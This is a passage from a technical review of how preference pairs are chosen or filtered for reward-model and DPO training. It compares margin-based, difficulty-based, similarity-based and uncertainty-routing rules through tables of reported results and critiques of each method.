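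The team trained a reward model on the HH-RLHF training data, ranked the pairs by the size of its margins, and trained new reward models on subsets ranging from the top 40% to the top 90%. They then trained three policies with reinforcement learning and, in a separate test, one with DPO. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's response to the preferred response in the dataset. Each subset column gives the best result among the sizes tried.

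| Policy | All pairs | Best random subset | Best large-margin subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% (70% of pairs) | 69.9% (40% of pairs) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |
| Llama 2 7B with DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% (90%) | 73.6% (60%) |

Choosing the best subset size on the test prompts inflates the results for both large-margin and random subsets, but in the reinforcement-learning experiments the large-margin subsets did better at nearly every size. The reason is less clear. The filtered reward models were about as accurate as those trained on random subsets, but they gave the labelled winner a higher average probability, which can happen simply because a model's score differences grow. Larger rewards act like a smaller β in reinforcement learning, so they may account for part of the gain there, but not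 for the gain with DPO, which has no separate reward model.

Deng and colleagues use the sign as well as the size, and combine two margins because explicit and implicit margins are only weakly correlated. Their method, BeeS, first trains a small policy on 2,000 random pairs to obtain implicit margins, and takes explicit margins from an existing reward model. It converts each margin to a number between 0 and 1, with 0 for a margin of −2 or below and 1 at an upper limit set from the data. If p₁ and p₂ are the two numbers, the pair's score is

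p₁p₂ / ( p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ).

Suppose the upper limit is 8. Two margins of 7 become 0.9 each and give a score of 0.99. Margins of 7 and −1 give 0.5, and margins of 7 and −2 give zero, so one low margin can demote a pair. An exact tie becomes 0.2 instead of 0.5, so the method treats a near tie as evidence against the label.

This rule also discards some correct labels. In Huang and colleagues' pair about the film plot, the reward model strongly favoured the wrong answer and the policy strongly favoured the correct refusal. BeeS would give that pair a score of zero whichever response was labelled as better.

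Deng and colleagues compared 2,000-pair subsets by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each. GPT-4 judged the trained models' responses on TL;DR (Reddit summaries), HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback (general instructions).

| Pairs selected | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Explicit margin, most positive | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Explicit margin, near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
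| Explicit margin, most negative | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Implicit margin, most positive | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit margin, near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Implicit margin, most negative | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| BeeS | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Near ties did worse than random pairs in all six comparisons, by 3 to 10 points, and the most negative pairs did far worse than near ties. The most positive pairs beat random ones in four of six comparisons. BeeS was always close to the best result, and its advantage was largest on TL;DR. The full TL;DR dataset is a weak baseline, though, because training on all 93,000 pairs gave a worse policy than training on 2,000 random ones.

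The advantage of combining margins was smaller with 6,000 pairs and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. On UltraFeedback, the base model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.3% with random pairs, 17.3% with all pairs, 19.3% with the largest implicit margins and 19.5% with BeeS. Across four combinations of model and dataset, BeeS beat the better single margin by 0.2 to 1.3 points. Filtering may matter less for stronger models. Compared with training on all pairs, BeeS raised the length-controlled win rate by 6.5 points for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.2 points for the 14B model.

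Large-margin subsets can also make training unstable. With β reduced from 0.1 to 0.01, two models trained on such subsets sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text, and their win rates fell by more than ten points. Lowering the learning rate or stopping after one pass prevented this.

### Filters that remove difficult pairs

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that some pairs are too difficult for a given model and make it worse. To measure difficulty, they split a dataset in half, trained a policy with DPO on each half, and calculated its loss on the other half. They repeated this with three random splits and averaged the losses.

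The loss for one pair is −log σ(signed implicit margin), so it is 0.03 at a margin of 3.5, 0.69 at a tie and 3.5 at a margin of −3.5. The most "difficult" pairs are therefore those where the policy strongly favours the rejected response, rather than near ties. Pairs that a model learned late in one run tended to be learned late in other runs too, so the difficulty ranking was fairly stable.

Gao and colleagues' method, Selective DPO, keeps the easiest half of UltraFeedback and trains on it in order of difficulty. On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral 7B had a length-controlled win rate of 27.1% with Selective DPO, compared with 15.1% with ordinary DPO on all pairs. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 24.9% and 18.2%. The ordinary DPO figures come from another team's paper, so differences in training may account for part of the gap. In Gao and colleagues' own experiments, shuffling the easy pairs gave similar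 results to sorting them, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the difficult ones.

Leaving out the filtered pairs lowered accuracy in maths. Mistral scored 40.7% on GSM8K before preference training, 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of half raised the Selective DPO score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues suggest that the filter had removed many maths pairs, and that the model often gave correct answers in the wrong format.

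They also tested whether the difficult pairs were mislabelled. Flipping the labels on the hardest 40% of a smaller dataset, Argilla-7k, did not prevent the decline in performance, so they concluded that wrong labels were not the main cause. But flipping every label helps only if more than half are wrong. If 30% were wrong, flipping would leave 70% wrong. The test therefore can't rule out a harmful minority of bad labels.

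Their examples suggest that both explanations are partly right. Around the 60th percentile of difficulty, the labels were correct but the tasks required arithmetic or translation from Japanese to Filipino. At least two of the three hardest pairs had wrong labels.

The main evidence for the capacity explanation comes from Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes. The best share of Argilla-7k to keep was 64% for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B and 81% for the 14B, so larger models could use more of the difficult pairs. But each model size had its own difficulty ranking, and larger models may be better at recognising wrong labels. If they ranked the mislabelled pairs as most difficult, removing a smaller share of the data would be enough to exclude them. Checking the labels in each discarded set would help to separate these explanations.

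### A later test of both ideas

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, reran Selective DPO using the published difficulty scores. Selective DPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than ordinary DPO in only two of five comparisons. With Llama 3 8B, it raised the raw win rate from 16.8% to 30.4% but slightly lowered the length-controlled rate, which fits Gao and colleagues' warning that their method favours longer responses. With the instruction-tuned Llama model, the length-controlled rate fell from 19.5% to 3.3%, which looks more like a failed training run than a fair test of the filter.

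Pang and colleagues also tested near ties more directly. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by judged quality gap, trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each, and found that pairs with wider gaps produced better policies on AlpacaEval 2. In this data, the preferred response never has the lower rating, so labels that contradict the ratings cannot explain the result.

The near ties were still useful as examples to imitate. Pang and colleagues used DPO on the pairs with wider gaps, then trained the model to imitate the preferred responses in the 7,387 closest pairs. This raised Llama's length-controlled win rate from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4%, although its score on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. Imitation uses only one response from each pair, and when both are about equally good, it hardly matters which one the annotator chose. This result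 is therefore not a reason to pay for labels on near ties.

### A filter that keeps difficult pairs

Qi and colleagues also rank pairs by the signed implicit margin, but they keep the lowest 10%. They take the margins from a Llama 3 model that already had preference training, then use the selected pairs to train other models. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model trained with DPO. The last column is SDPO, a baseline that the team attributes to Gao and colleagues and describes as favouring large policy margins.

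| Dataset | Lowest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs | SDPO, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% | 16.6% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% | 17.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% | 16.7% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% | 18.1% |

The low-margin pairs beat random ones on every dataset, but only by 0.9 to 1.3 points. With 805 test prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is about 1.4 points, so consistency across datasets is stronger evidence than any one result. The SDPO comparison is not quite fair to Gao and colleagues, because they kept half of UltraFeedback and warned that very small subsets contain only the simplest pairs.

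Low-margin pairs also produced better reward models than random pairs, by 1.3 to 4.0 points on RewardBench. Length explains some of this, since on Skywork, taking the longest 10% of pairs gave more than a quarter of the improvement. But in three of the four datasets, the reward models trained on low-margin pairs were worse at judging reasoning than those trained on random pairs.

Qi and colleagues justify their rule by pointing out that DPO gives more weight to pairs with smaller margins. Their argument assumes that margins are not negative, and they describe negative ones as undesirable, but their ranking puts the pairs with the most negative margins first. If a quarter of the margins are negative, as Wang, Zheng and colleagues found with reward models on HH-RLHF, every pair in the lowest 10% has a negative margin.

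An experiment with different subset sizes suggests that the most negative pairs are harmful. On SHP, a reward model trained on the lowest 5% reached 62.8% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for the lowest 10%. A shortage of data is unlikely to be the cause, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and about 6,000 pairs were enough to reach 73.3% on UltraFeedback. The lowest 5% of SHP may contain an especially large share of wrong labels, though the team did not test a random 5% for comparison.

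### Whether the two camps conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from using the word "difficult" for both near ties and negative margins. The studies use different margins and treat negative ones differently.

| Study | Margin | Pairs kept | Pairs with a large negative margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Explicit and implicit | Highest scores, 10% or less | Removed |
| Lin, Lu and colleagues | Explicit, size only | Widest 40% to 90% | Kept |
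| Gao and colleagues | Implicit | Highest 50% | Removed |
| Pang and colleagues | Judged gap | Three groups compared | None in the data |
| Qi and colleagues | Implicit | Lowest 10% | Kept first |

Of the filters in the table, only Qi and colleagues' is meant to keep near ties. Its success is only weak evidence for the near-tie rule, because it ranks pairs with the most negative margins ahead of near ties. DPO did poorly on near ties when Deng and colleagues and Pang and colleagues tested them separately. Qi and colleagues' success also conflicts with other results on negative margins. On UltraFeedback, the pairs with the most negative implicit margins in Deng and colleagues' study gave a win rate of 37%, against 83% for random pairs, while Qi and colleagues' lowest-margin pairs slightly outperformed random pairs.

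Subset size may explain part of this. Deng and colleagues took about 3% of the dataset after removing outliers, whereas Qi and colleagues took 10%, so the worst labels would make up a smaller share of their subset. The model used to calculate the margins may matter too. Deng and colleagues trained theirs on a sample of the same dataset, so a negative margin means a label contradicts the pattern in the other labels. Qi and colleagues used a model from another team, which may have learned different preferences. A negative margin could then mark a preference in the dataset that the model had not learned. Filtering the same dataset with both models would test this explanation.

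The evaluations do not reuse the filters' reward models, which removes one possible source of bias. Gao and colleagues used the reward model ArmoRM to score many of their training runs, but not to choose the pairs. Another bias remains because GPT-4 judges many of the final policies. When Lin, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel 512 pairs from HH-RLHF, it agreed with the human label on 83% of pairs in the top fifth by margin, but on less than half of those in the bottom fifth. Their filter therefore tends to keep labels that GPT-4 agrees with, so human judges might see less improvement.

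### From filtering to labelling

A rule that chooses pairs before labelling can select for the size of the margin, as a filter does, but not for its sign, which depends on the response the annotator prefers. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the annotator agreed with the policy on only 63% of the pairs with the widest gaps within prompts. The rest would have had large negative margins, which Deng and colleagues found harmful. Mixing large positive and large negative margins may be one reason why selecting for large margins did badly in that experiment but helps when filtering labelled pairs.

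A developer could label wide pairs and discard those where the annotator disagrees with the policy. At 63% agreement, this would require about 1.6 labels for every pair kept. It would also discard the policy's confident mistakes, which Muldrew and colleagues hoped to find.

Lin, Lu and colleagues' filter ignores the sign of the margin, so in principle a developer could use it before labelling. But their reward model had already trained on the labels of the pairs it ranked. Training moves each margin towards agreeing with the label, which can shift a mislabelled pair's margin from clearly negative to near zero. The small-margin group may therefore contain more wrong labels than if the reward model had not trained on those labels. This fits the finding that reward models trained on the pairs with the smallest margins were less than 50% accurate, since pure noise would give about 50%.

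Selecting pairs with clean labels can also reduce variety. *RA-DPO* (2026) tested this on sexism detection, using data with six annotators' votes for each case. With 554 training pairs, selecting for annotator agreement lowered a Llama model's score by 3.3 points compared with random selection, and drawing randomly from the unanimous cases lowered it by 3.0. The researchers then replaced every label with one randomly chosen annotator's vote, which flipped 17% of the labels in the random set and none in the unanimous one. This lowered the score of the model trained on random pairs by only 1.7 points, so the noisy random set still matched the clean selection. The researchers attribute the loss from selection to the narrower range of cases it leaves.

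## Rules that combine the two

In the filtering studies, pairs with wide explicit margins often had reliable labels, while Yang and colleagues got their best policies from pairs with small implicit margins. These findings are compatible because they concern different margins, so a developer can look for pairs that a reward model separates clearly but the policy does not. Another way to combine the two rules is to send uncertain pairs to an expensive annotator and label the rest automatically.

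### Alignment potential

Huang and colleagues start from the solution behind DPO, which implies that the best policy's implicit margin on every pair equals the explicit margin. The distance the policy still has to cover on a pair is therefore

remaining distance = | explicit margin − implicit margin |,

where both margins keep their signs. DPO always pushes the winner's implicit reward up relative to the loser's, so it cannot correct an implicit margin that is already too wide. Dropping the absolute value gives such pairs a negative score:

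signed gap = explicit margin − implicit margin.

The trouble with the signed gap is that it gives its highest scores to pairs on which the two models strongly disagree. The earlier pair about the Zulu soldiers, with an explicit margin of 6.2 and an implicit margin of −5.5, has a signed gap of 11.7. That is nearly seven times the dataset's average, yet the reward model is the one that is wrong. Taking the absolute value of each margin separately gives

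alignment potential = | explicit margin | − | implicit margin |.

The pair now scores 0.7, below the average of about 1.3.

Suppose the policy's implicit rewards for A, B, C and D in the running example are 0.5, 2.0, −1.5 and 0.3.

| Pair | Explicit margin | Implicit margin | Signed gap | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B | 0.2 | −1.5 | 1.7 | −1.3 |
| A-C | 1.6 | 2.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
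| A-D | 3.5 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| B-C | 1.4 | 3.5 | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| B-D | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| C-D | 1.9 | −1.8 | 3.7 | 0.1 |

The signed gap selects C-D, where the two models rank the responses in opposite orders. Alignment potential selects A-D, which has a wide gap under the reward model and almost none under the policy.

Alignment potential also ranks the policy's confident mistakes lower. If the reward model had been right about the Zulu soldiers and the policy wrong, the score would still have been 0.7, and the developer would have passed over the kind of pair that Muldrew and colleagues hoped to find. Because the score uses absolute values, it doesn't show which model is wrong. Huang and colleagues checked the labels by taking the top 10% of pairs under each score and having GPT-4 judge a sample of 1,000. GPT-4 agreed with the reward model more often on the pairs with high alignment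 potential. This confirms that the labels are cleaner, but it doesn't measure how many useful corrections the rule discards.

For the main test, the team kept the top 40% of a preference dataset, about 24,000 pairs, and trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on them with SimPO. Choosing the widest explicit margins and choosing the smallest implicit margins both beat a random 40%, but alignment potential did best on every benchmark. It beat random selection on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for one model and 6.2 for the other, and on Arena-Hard by 4.7 and 7.1 points. It also came first with a different reward model, and with DPO instead of SimPO.

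Some of that lead may come from tuning a setting that the single-margin rules don't have. The two margins have different units, and this setting, the multiplier β on the implicit reward, determines how much each one counts. The ranking approaches the explicit margin's as β nears zero and the implicit margin's as β grows. In practice, the team divided each margin by its standard deviation across the dataset and multiplied the implicit one by a weight between 0.25 and 5. They used weights of 1 and 2.5 in the 40% experiments and weights from 0.5 to 5 in later ones.

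Huang and colleagues also prove that always choosing the pair with the largest remaining distance takes less than half as many updates as random choice to reach the same error. The proof needs several strong assumptions:

- Every response has its own adjustable parameter, so an update changes only the two responses in the pair.
- The selection rule knows the true reward.
- The labels are exact Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of single votes.
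- The learning rate is the best possible one at every step, which makes each update set the pair's implicit margin equal to its explicit margin.

In a simulation with ten responses per prompt, random choice needed about six times as many updates. But the theorem applies to the remaining distance, which ranks confident mistakes first, and not to alignment potential, which ranks them low.

The advantage shrank when the policy generated its own data. The team started with 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, had the policy rewrite them into new ones, and added the best 10,000 of the resulting pairs. Across two models and two training methods, alignment potential beat selection by explicit margin by 0.1 to 2.9 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. In a variant, the team selected the prompts before rewriting them. This gave a lower length-controlled win rate than adding 10,000 ordinary UltraFeedback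 prompts in three of the four combinations of model and training method. Rewriting a prompt produces new responses with new margins, so the new pairs may lack the quality that the rule selected for.

Alignment potential ignores the signs of the reward margins, so it can be computed before anyone labels the pairs. It is less clear that it is a good way to spend a labelling budget. It picks pairs on which the reward model is confident, so if the reward model is reliable, the developer can use its preferences as labels without paying for new ones. If the reward model is unreliable, a wide explicit margin is weak evidence of a reliable label. All of these experiments used labels from a reward model, so they don't settle the question.

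### Quality gap relative to other differences

Two responses can differ in quality and also in length, format, tone and wording. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, treat the difference in quality as the lesson and everything else as noise. Their distance-calibrated reward margin, or DCRM, is

( σ(explicit margin) − 0.5 ) / ( edit distance + log-probability difference + 1 ).

The edit distance is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other. The log-probability difference is the absolute difference between the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses. If two pairs both have an explicit margin of 1, but the denominator is 50 for the first and 500 for the second, the first pair scores ten times as high because its responses are more similar.

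D-optimal design, by contrast, favours pairs with very different features. Both approaches can make sense because they are used to train different models. A reward model has to learn how much each quality matters, whereas a policy trained with DPO tends to learn whatever separates the winners from the losers.

Huang and Goyal trained three small models on several versions of UltraFeedback. In some versions, both responses came from the same model, and a reward model chose the best and worst of five. In others, one response came from Gemma 2 9B and one from the weaker Mistral 7B, and either the reward model picked the winner or Gemma's response was always labeled the winner. Llama 3.2 1B started with a length-controlled win rate of 14.2% on AlpacaEval. This rose to 22.8% with training on its own responses and to 20.0% with mixed pairs judged by the reward model, but fell to 10.3% when Gemma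 always won. Curci and colleagues also got poor results with fixed pairs of models.

Across all the trained models, the correlation between a dataset's average DCRM and the improvement in win rate was 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the explicit margin alone. The benefit levelled off at high values of DCRM. The log-probability difference alone correlated almost as strongly, at −0.55. That could partly reflect the benefit of training on the policy's own responses, which had by far the smallest log-probability differences for Llama 2 7B. But this doesn't fully explain the correlation, because for Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma's responses had smaller differences than the policy's own and gave a slightly higher win rate, 24.6%.

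A more direct test changes the pairing but keeps the pool of responses fixed. The team took the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the best and worst of the five responses. In the four comparisons for Llama 2 and Llama 3.2, the win rate rose by 0.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.3 points. Each gain is small enough to be chance, but all four comparisons favored the highest-DCRM pairs. With Llama 3.2 1B's own responses, the new pairs had an average edit distance of 356 instead of 434, and the average explicit margin fell only from 0.042 to 0.036. Xiao and colleagues also found that the widest available gap was not the best one.

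Choosing pairs by similarity alone gave little improvement. When the explicit margin was removed from the formula, so that it selected the most similar responses, Llama 2 7B reached only 14.8%, compared with 22.4% with the full formula and 12.6% before training. Near-duplicates are therefore poor training pairs for a policy as well as for a reward model. DCRM could still select some of them, because its numerator never exceeds 0.5 while its denominator has no upper limit. For example, a pair with a margin of 0.2 and a denominator of 10 scores about four times as high as a pair with a margin of 3.5 and a denominator of 400.

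### Sending uncertain pairs to a better judge

Many developers have two annotators, one cheap and one reliable. *CAMEL* (2026) looks for near ties to decide between a quick verdict and a slower one. Its reward model answers "A" or "B", and its confidence is the absolute difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. Wrong answers cluster where this difference is small, so the model writes a longer analysis only for those pairs. Like uncertainty sampling, this rule can waste effort on equally good responses.

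Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, try to avoid that waste. They trained a model to compare two responses directly, using 6,766 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference, and calculated its uncertainty about each new pair as

u = √( 1 + λ φᵀΣφ ),

where φ describes the pair, Σ is the covariance left after training, and λ is a scaling factor. The value of u is high for pairs unlike the training data, whatever their margin. Pairs above a threshold go to DeepSeek-R1, a much slower reasoning model.

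On the RewardBench test, the comparison model alone was right 87.3% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 was right 92.3% of the time. Sending the most uncertain 24% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 gave 90.6% accuracy, compared with 88.2% for a random 24%. On RM-Bench, which is harder, sending the most uncertain 44% raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for a random 44%. DeepSeek-R1 took longer to judge the uncertain pairs, but choosing by uncertainty was still more accurate than choosing at random when both took about 540 seconds on RewardBench (90.6% compared with 89.1%).

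The effect on a trained policy was much smaller. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning on about 20,000 prompts and sent roughly 18% of the comparisons to DeepSeek-R1. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.5% when they chose those comparisons by uncertainty, 26.0% when they chose them at random and 25.4% without DeepSeek-R1. These experiments compare uncertainty with random routing, so they do not show whether uncertainty is a better signal than a small margin.

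### Adding free labels to paid ones

*CoAct* uses a wide-gap rule within each prompt and an uncertainty rule across prompts. It is meant for questions with a definite final answer, and each round has six steps:

1. The policy writes eight responses to each question. An answer's consistency is the share of the eight responses that reach it.
2. A response with the most common answer becomes the preferred one, and a response with the rarest answer becomes the rejected one.
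3. The annotator checks 150 pairs whose preferred answers have the lowest consistency, and reverses the label where necessary.
4. The annotator also checks 150 pairs from those above a consistency threshold of four or five out of eight. The rest of the pairs above the threshold enter training unchecked.
5. The policy writes new questions modelled on confident ones that the annotator confirmed, and labels them by the same vote.
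6. The policy trains on all these pairs with DPO, plus a term that raises the probability of the preferred responses.

The fourth step looks for confident mistakes. For each confident question, the system measures the distance, in the policy's internal features, to the nearest question that the annotator confirmed in the previous round, then sends the most distant ones to the annotator. In the fourth round with Llama 3 8B, 83% to 87% of the labels selected this way were wrong, compared with 70% to 74% for the least consistent of the confident pairs and far fewer for pairs chosen at random. An unfamiliar question was thus a better sign of a confident mistake than slightly lower consistency. With so many labels wrong, few confirmed questions remain as examples for new ones. On GSM8K, an error rate of 83% leaves about 26 of the 150 confirmed.

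GPT-5 labeled the pairs with access to the correct answers, and results were similar without that access. The table gives accuracy for Llama 3 8B after four rounds. The strongest competing method first selects prompts with high text entropy, then the pairs with the smallest implicit margins.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | WebInstruct (physics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 34.6% | 12.1% | 9.6% |
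| High entropy, then smallest margin | 39.4% | 13.1% | 14.9% |
| *CoAct*, checked pairs only | 36.4% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| With unchecked pairs | 41.2% | 12.1% | 15.2% |
| With new questions | 39.9% | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| With both | 43.6% | 14.5% | 16.0% |

The full method did best on all three tests because of the free labels, which raised the training set from 300 pairs per round to between 865 and 1,421. With the checked pairs alone, it did worse than the strongest rival on every test, so its rule for choosing which pairs to check does not explain the gain. A fairer test of that rule would add free labels to the rival methods too.

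With Qwen3 4B, the lead over the best competing method was 4.8 points on MATH, 1.5 on WebInstruct and 0.3 on GSM8K, where every method was already above 93%. The WebInstruct test has only 156 questions, so the 1.5-point lead is about two questions. Free labels also depend on a policy that is often right. Llama 3 8B started at 4.6% on MATH, and after the first round the full method scored 8.5% while random selection scored 11.4%.

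*CoAct* justifies the mixture with a formula for how many correct labels it is worth:

N_eff = N_o + N_ai (1 − 2ε)²,

where N_o is the number of checked labels, N_ai the number of free ones and ε the share of free labels that are wrong. With 300 checked labels and 700 free ones, of which 20% are wrong, the mixture would be worth 552 correct labels. The accompanying theorem then states that training on the checked labels alone leaves the policy at least √(552/300), or 1.36, times as far from the best one.

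That conclusion doesn't follow. The proof divides one upper limit on the error by another, and the ratio of the errors themselves could be very different. The factor (1 − 2ε)² is also the largest share of its information that a noisy label can keep, whereas the argument needs the smallest. With 20% of labels flipped, a label keeps 36% of its information at an exact tie but only about 6% at a true margin of 3.5, which would make the 700 free labels worth 42 correct ones instead of 252. Confident pairs are probably closer to the second case. The formula also assumes that errors occur at random, whereas the check for confident mistakes works because errors are concentrated on unfamiliar questions.

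### Correcting an AI's labels

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) first has GPT-4o label every pair. It then trains a reward model on those labels and ranks the pairs by signed explicit margin, which is negative when the reward model's ranking contradicts GPT-4o's label. Plotted from highest to lowest, the margins fall steeply, flatten out, and fall steeply again. GPT-4o's labels are mostly right before the first bend, and many are wrong after the second.

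If the first bend is at a margin of 3, the method reverses every label with a margin below −3 without human review. People label the pairs just above that point. In the running example, if GPT-4o had labelled D better than A, the margin would be −3.5 and the method would reverse the label. If it had labelled C better than A, the margin would be −1.6 and the pair could go to a person. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels with clearly positive margins. The process runs on a random quarter of the dataset, and people label 4% of that quarter in each round.

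On Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, human labels for 6% of the full dataset raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On Reddit summaries, labeling 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The team then used the final reward model to relabel the full dataset and trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the new labels with DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the Qwen model's responses from before and after this training.

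| Labels | Helpful and harmless | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The "human" labels were partly artificial. The team trained a reward model on the datasets' original labels, then reversed the 25% of helpful and harmless labels and 20% of summary labels that didn't match its predictions. Every label therefore agrees with a reward model, which makes the labels easier for another reward model to learn. Real annotators would probably make the most mistakes on the pairs this method sends them, since many are close or ambiguous. The accuracy figures are therefore probably too high. The win rates are better evidence because Claude judged the responses without using those labels.

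The way human labels were used in training mattered as much as which pairs people labelled. In a test that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, the full method, which repeated the human labels and filtered the AI ones, reached 87.7% accuracy on the helpful and harmless data after five rounds. Without those two steps, accuracy was 75.8%, almost the same as the 75.7% with no human labels. The few human corrections had almost no effect while many wrong AI labels stayed in the training set.

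### Changing the margin over time

*RLTHF* also tests a schedule that starts training with wide gaps and gradually adds closer pairs. A setting called the back-off ratio controls how far above the unreliable region an AI label's margin must be before the pair enters the next training set. The ratio is 60% for the first three rounds, then 40%, 20% and finally 10%. Meanwhile, people keep labelling pairs from the low end.

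When the team compared different ratios, high ones gave larger improvements in the first round, and low ones gave faster improvement later. They explain that wrong labels are the main problem at first, but the lack of variety among wide-gap pairs matters more once the labels are cleaner. Gao and colleagues, however, found that sorting pairs from easy to difficult worked about as well as shuffling them. Their labels stayed the same throughout training, so a schedule may help mainly when label quality improves between rounds.

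A developer can also aim for a fixed mixture of margins. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) does this in a benchmark that tests reward models on sequences of actions by AI agents. Three AI judges score each sequence from 1 to 5, and the benchmark balances pairs whose median scores differ by one point with pairs that differ by two or more. Tied scores and large disagreements between judges lead to a second review, and the benchmark leaves out cases that remain ambiguous. Developers can use it to measure accuracy on close and wide pairs separately, but because it is designed for testing, it does not establish which mixture is best for training.

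### The combined rules compared

The table includes three rules from earlier sections that also use more than the size of one margin. The last column refers to labels from the annotator whose time the developer wants to save.

| Rule | Inputs | Pairs it favours | Can it run before labels exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal design | Response features and predicted scores | Uncertain outcomes and large feature differences | Yes, using features alone at first |
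| DeltaUCB | Predicted scores and their uncertainties | The largest margin that the uncertainties allow | Yes, once a reward model can predict scores |
| Two-step rule of Muldrew and colleagues | Text entropy and implicit margins | Wide implicit margins on prompts with many possible answers | Yes, but the margins are zero until the policy has had some preference training |
| Alignment potential | Reward-model scores and the policy's probabilities | Wide explicit and small implicit margins | Yes, with an existing reward model |
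| DCRM | Reward-model scores, reference-model probabilities and the text | Wide explicit margins between similar responses | Yes, with an existing reward model |
| *CAMEL* | The reward model's probabilities for its two verdicts | Near ties | Yes, with an existing reward model |
| Routing by Xu, Lu and colleagues | Features from a trained comparison model | Pairs unlike its training data | Yes, after training on earlier labels |
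| *CoAct* | Eight responses per question, with final answers | Low consistency, or high consistency on unfamiliar questions | Yes, but the check for confident mistakes needs labels from an earlier round |
| *RLTHF* | AI labels for every pair and a reward model trained on them | Low signed margins, except the most negative | Yes, but only after an AI has labelled every pair |
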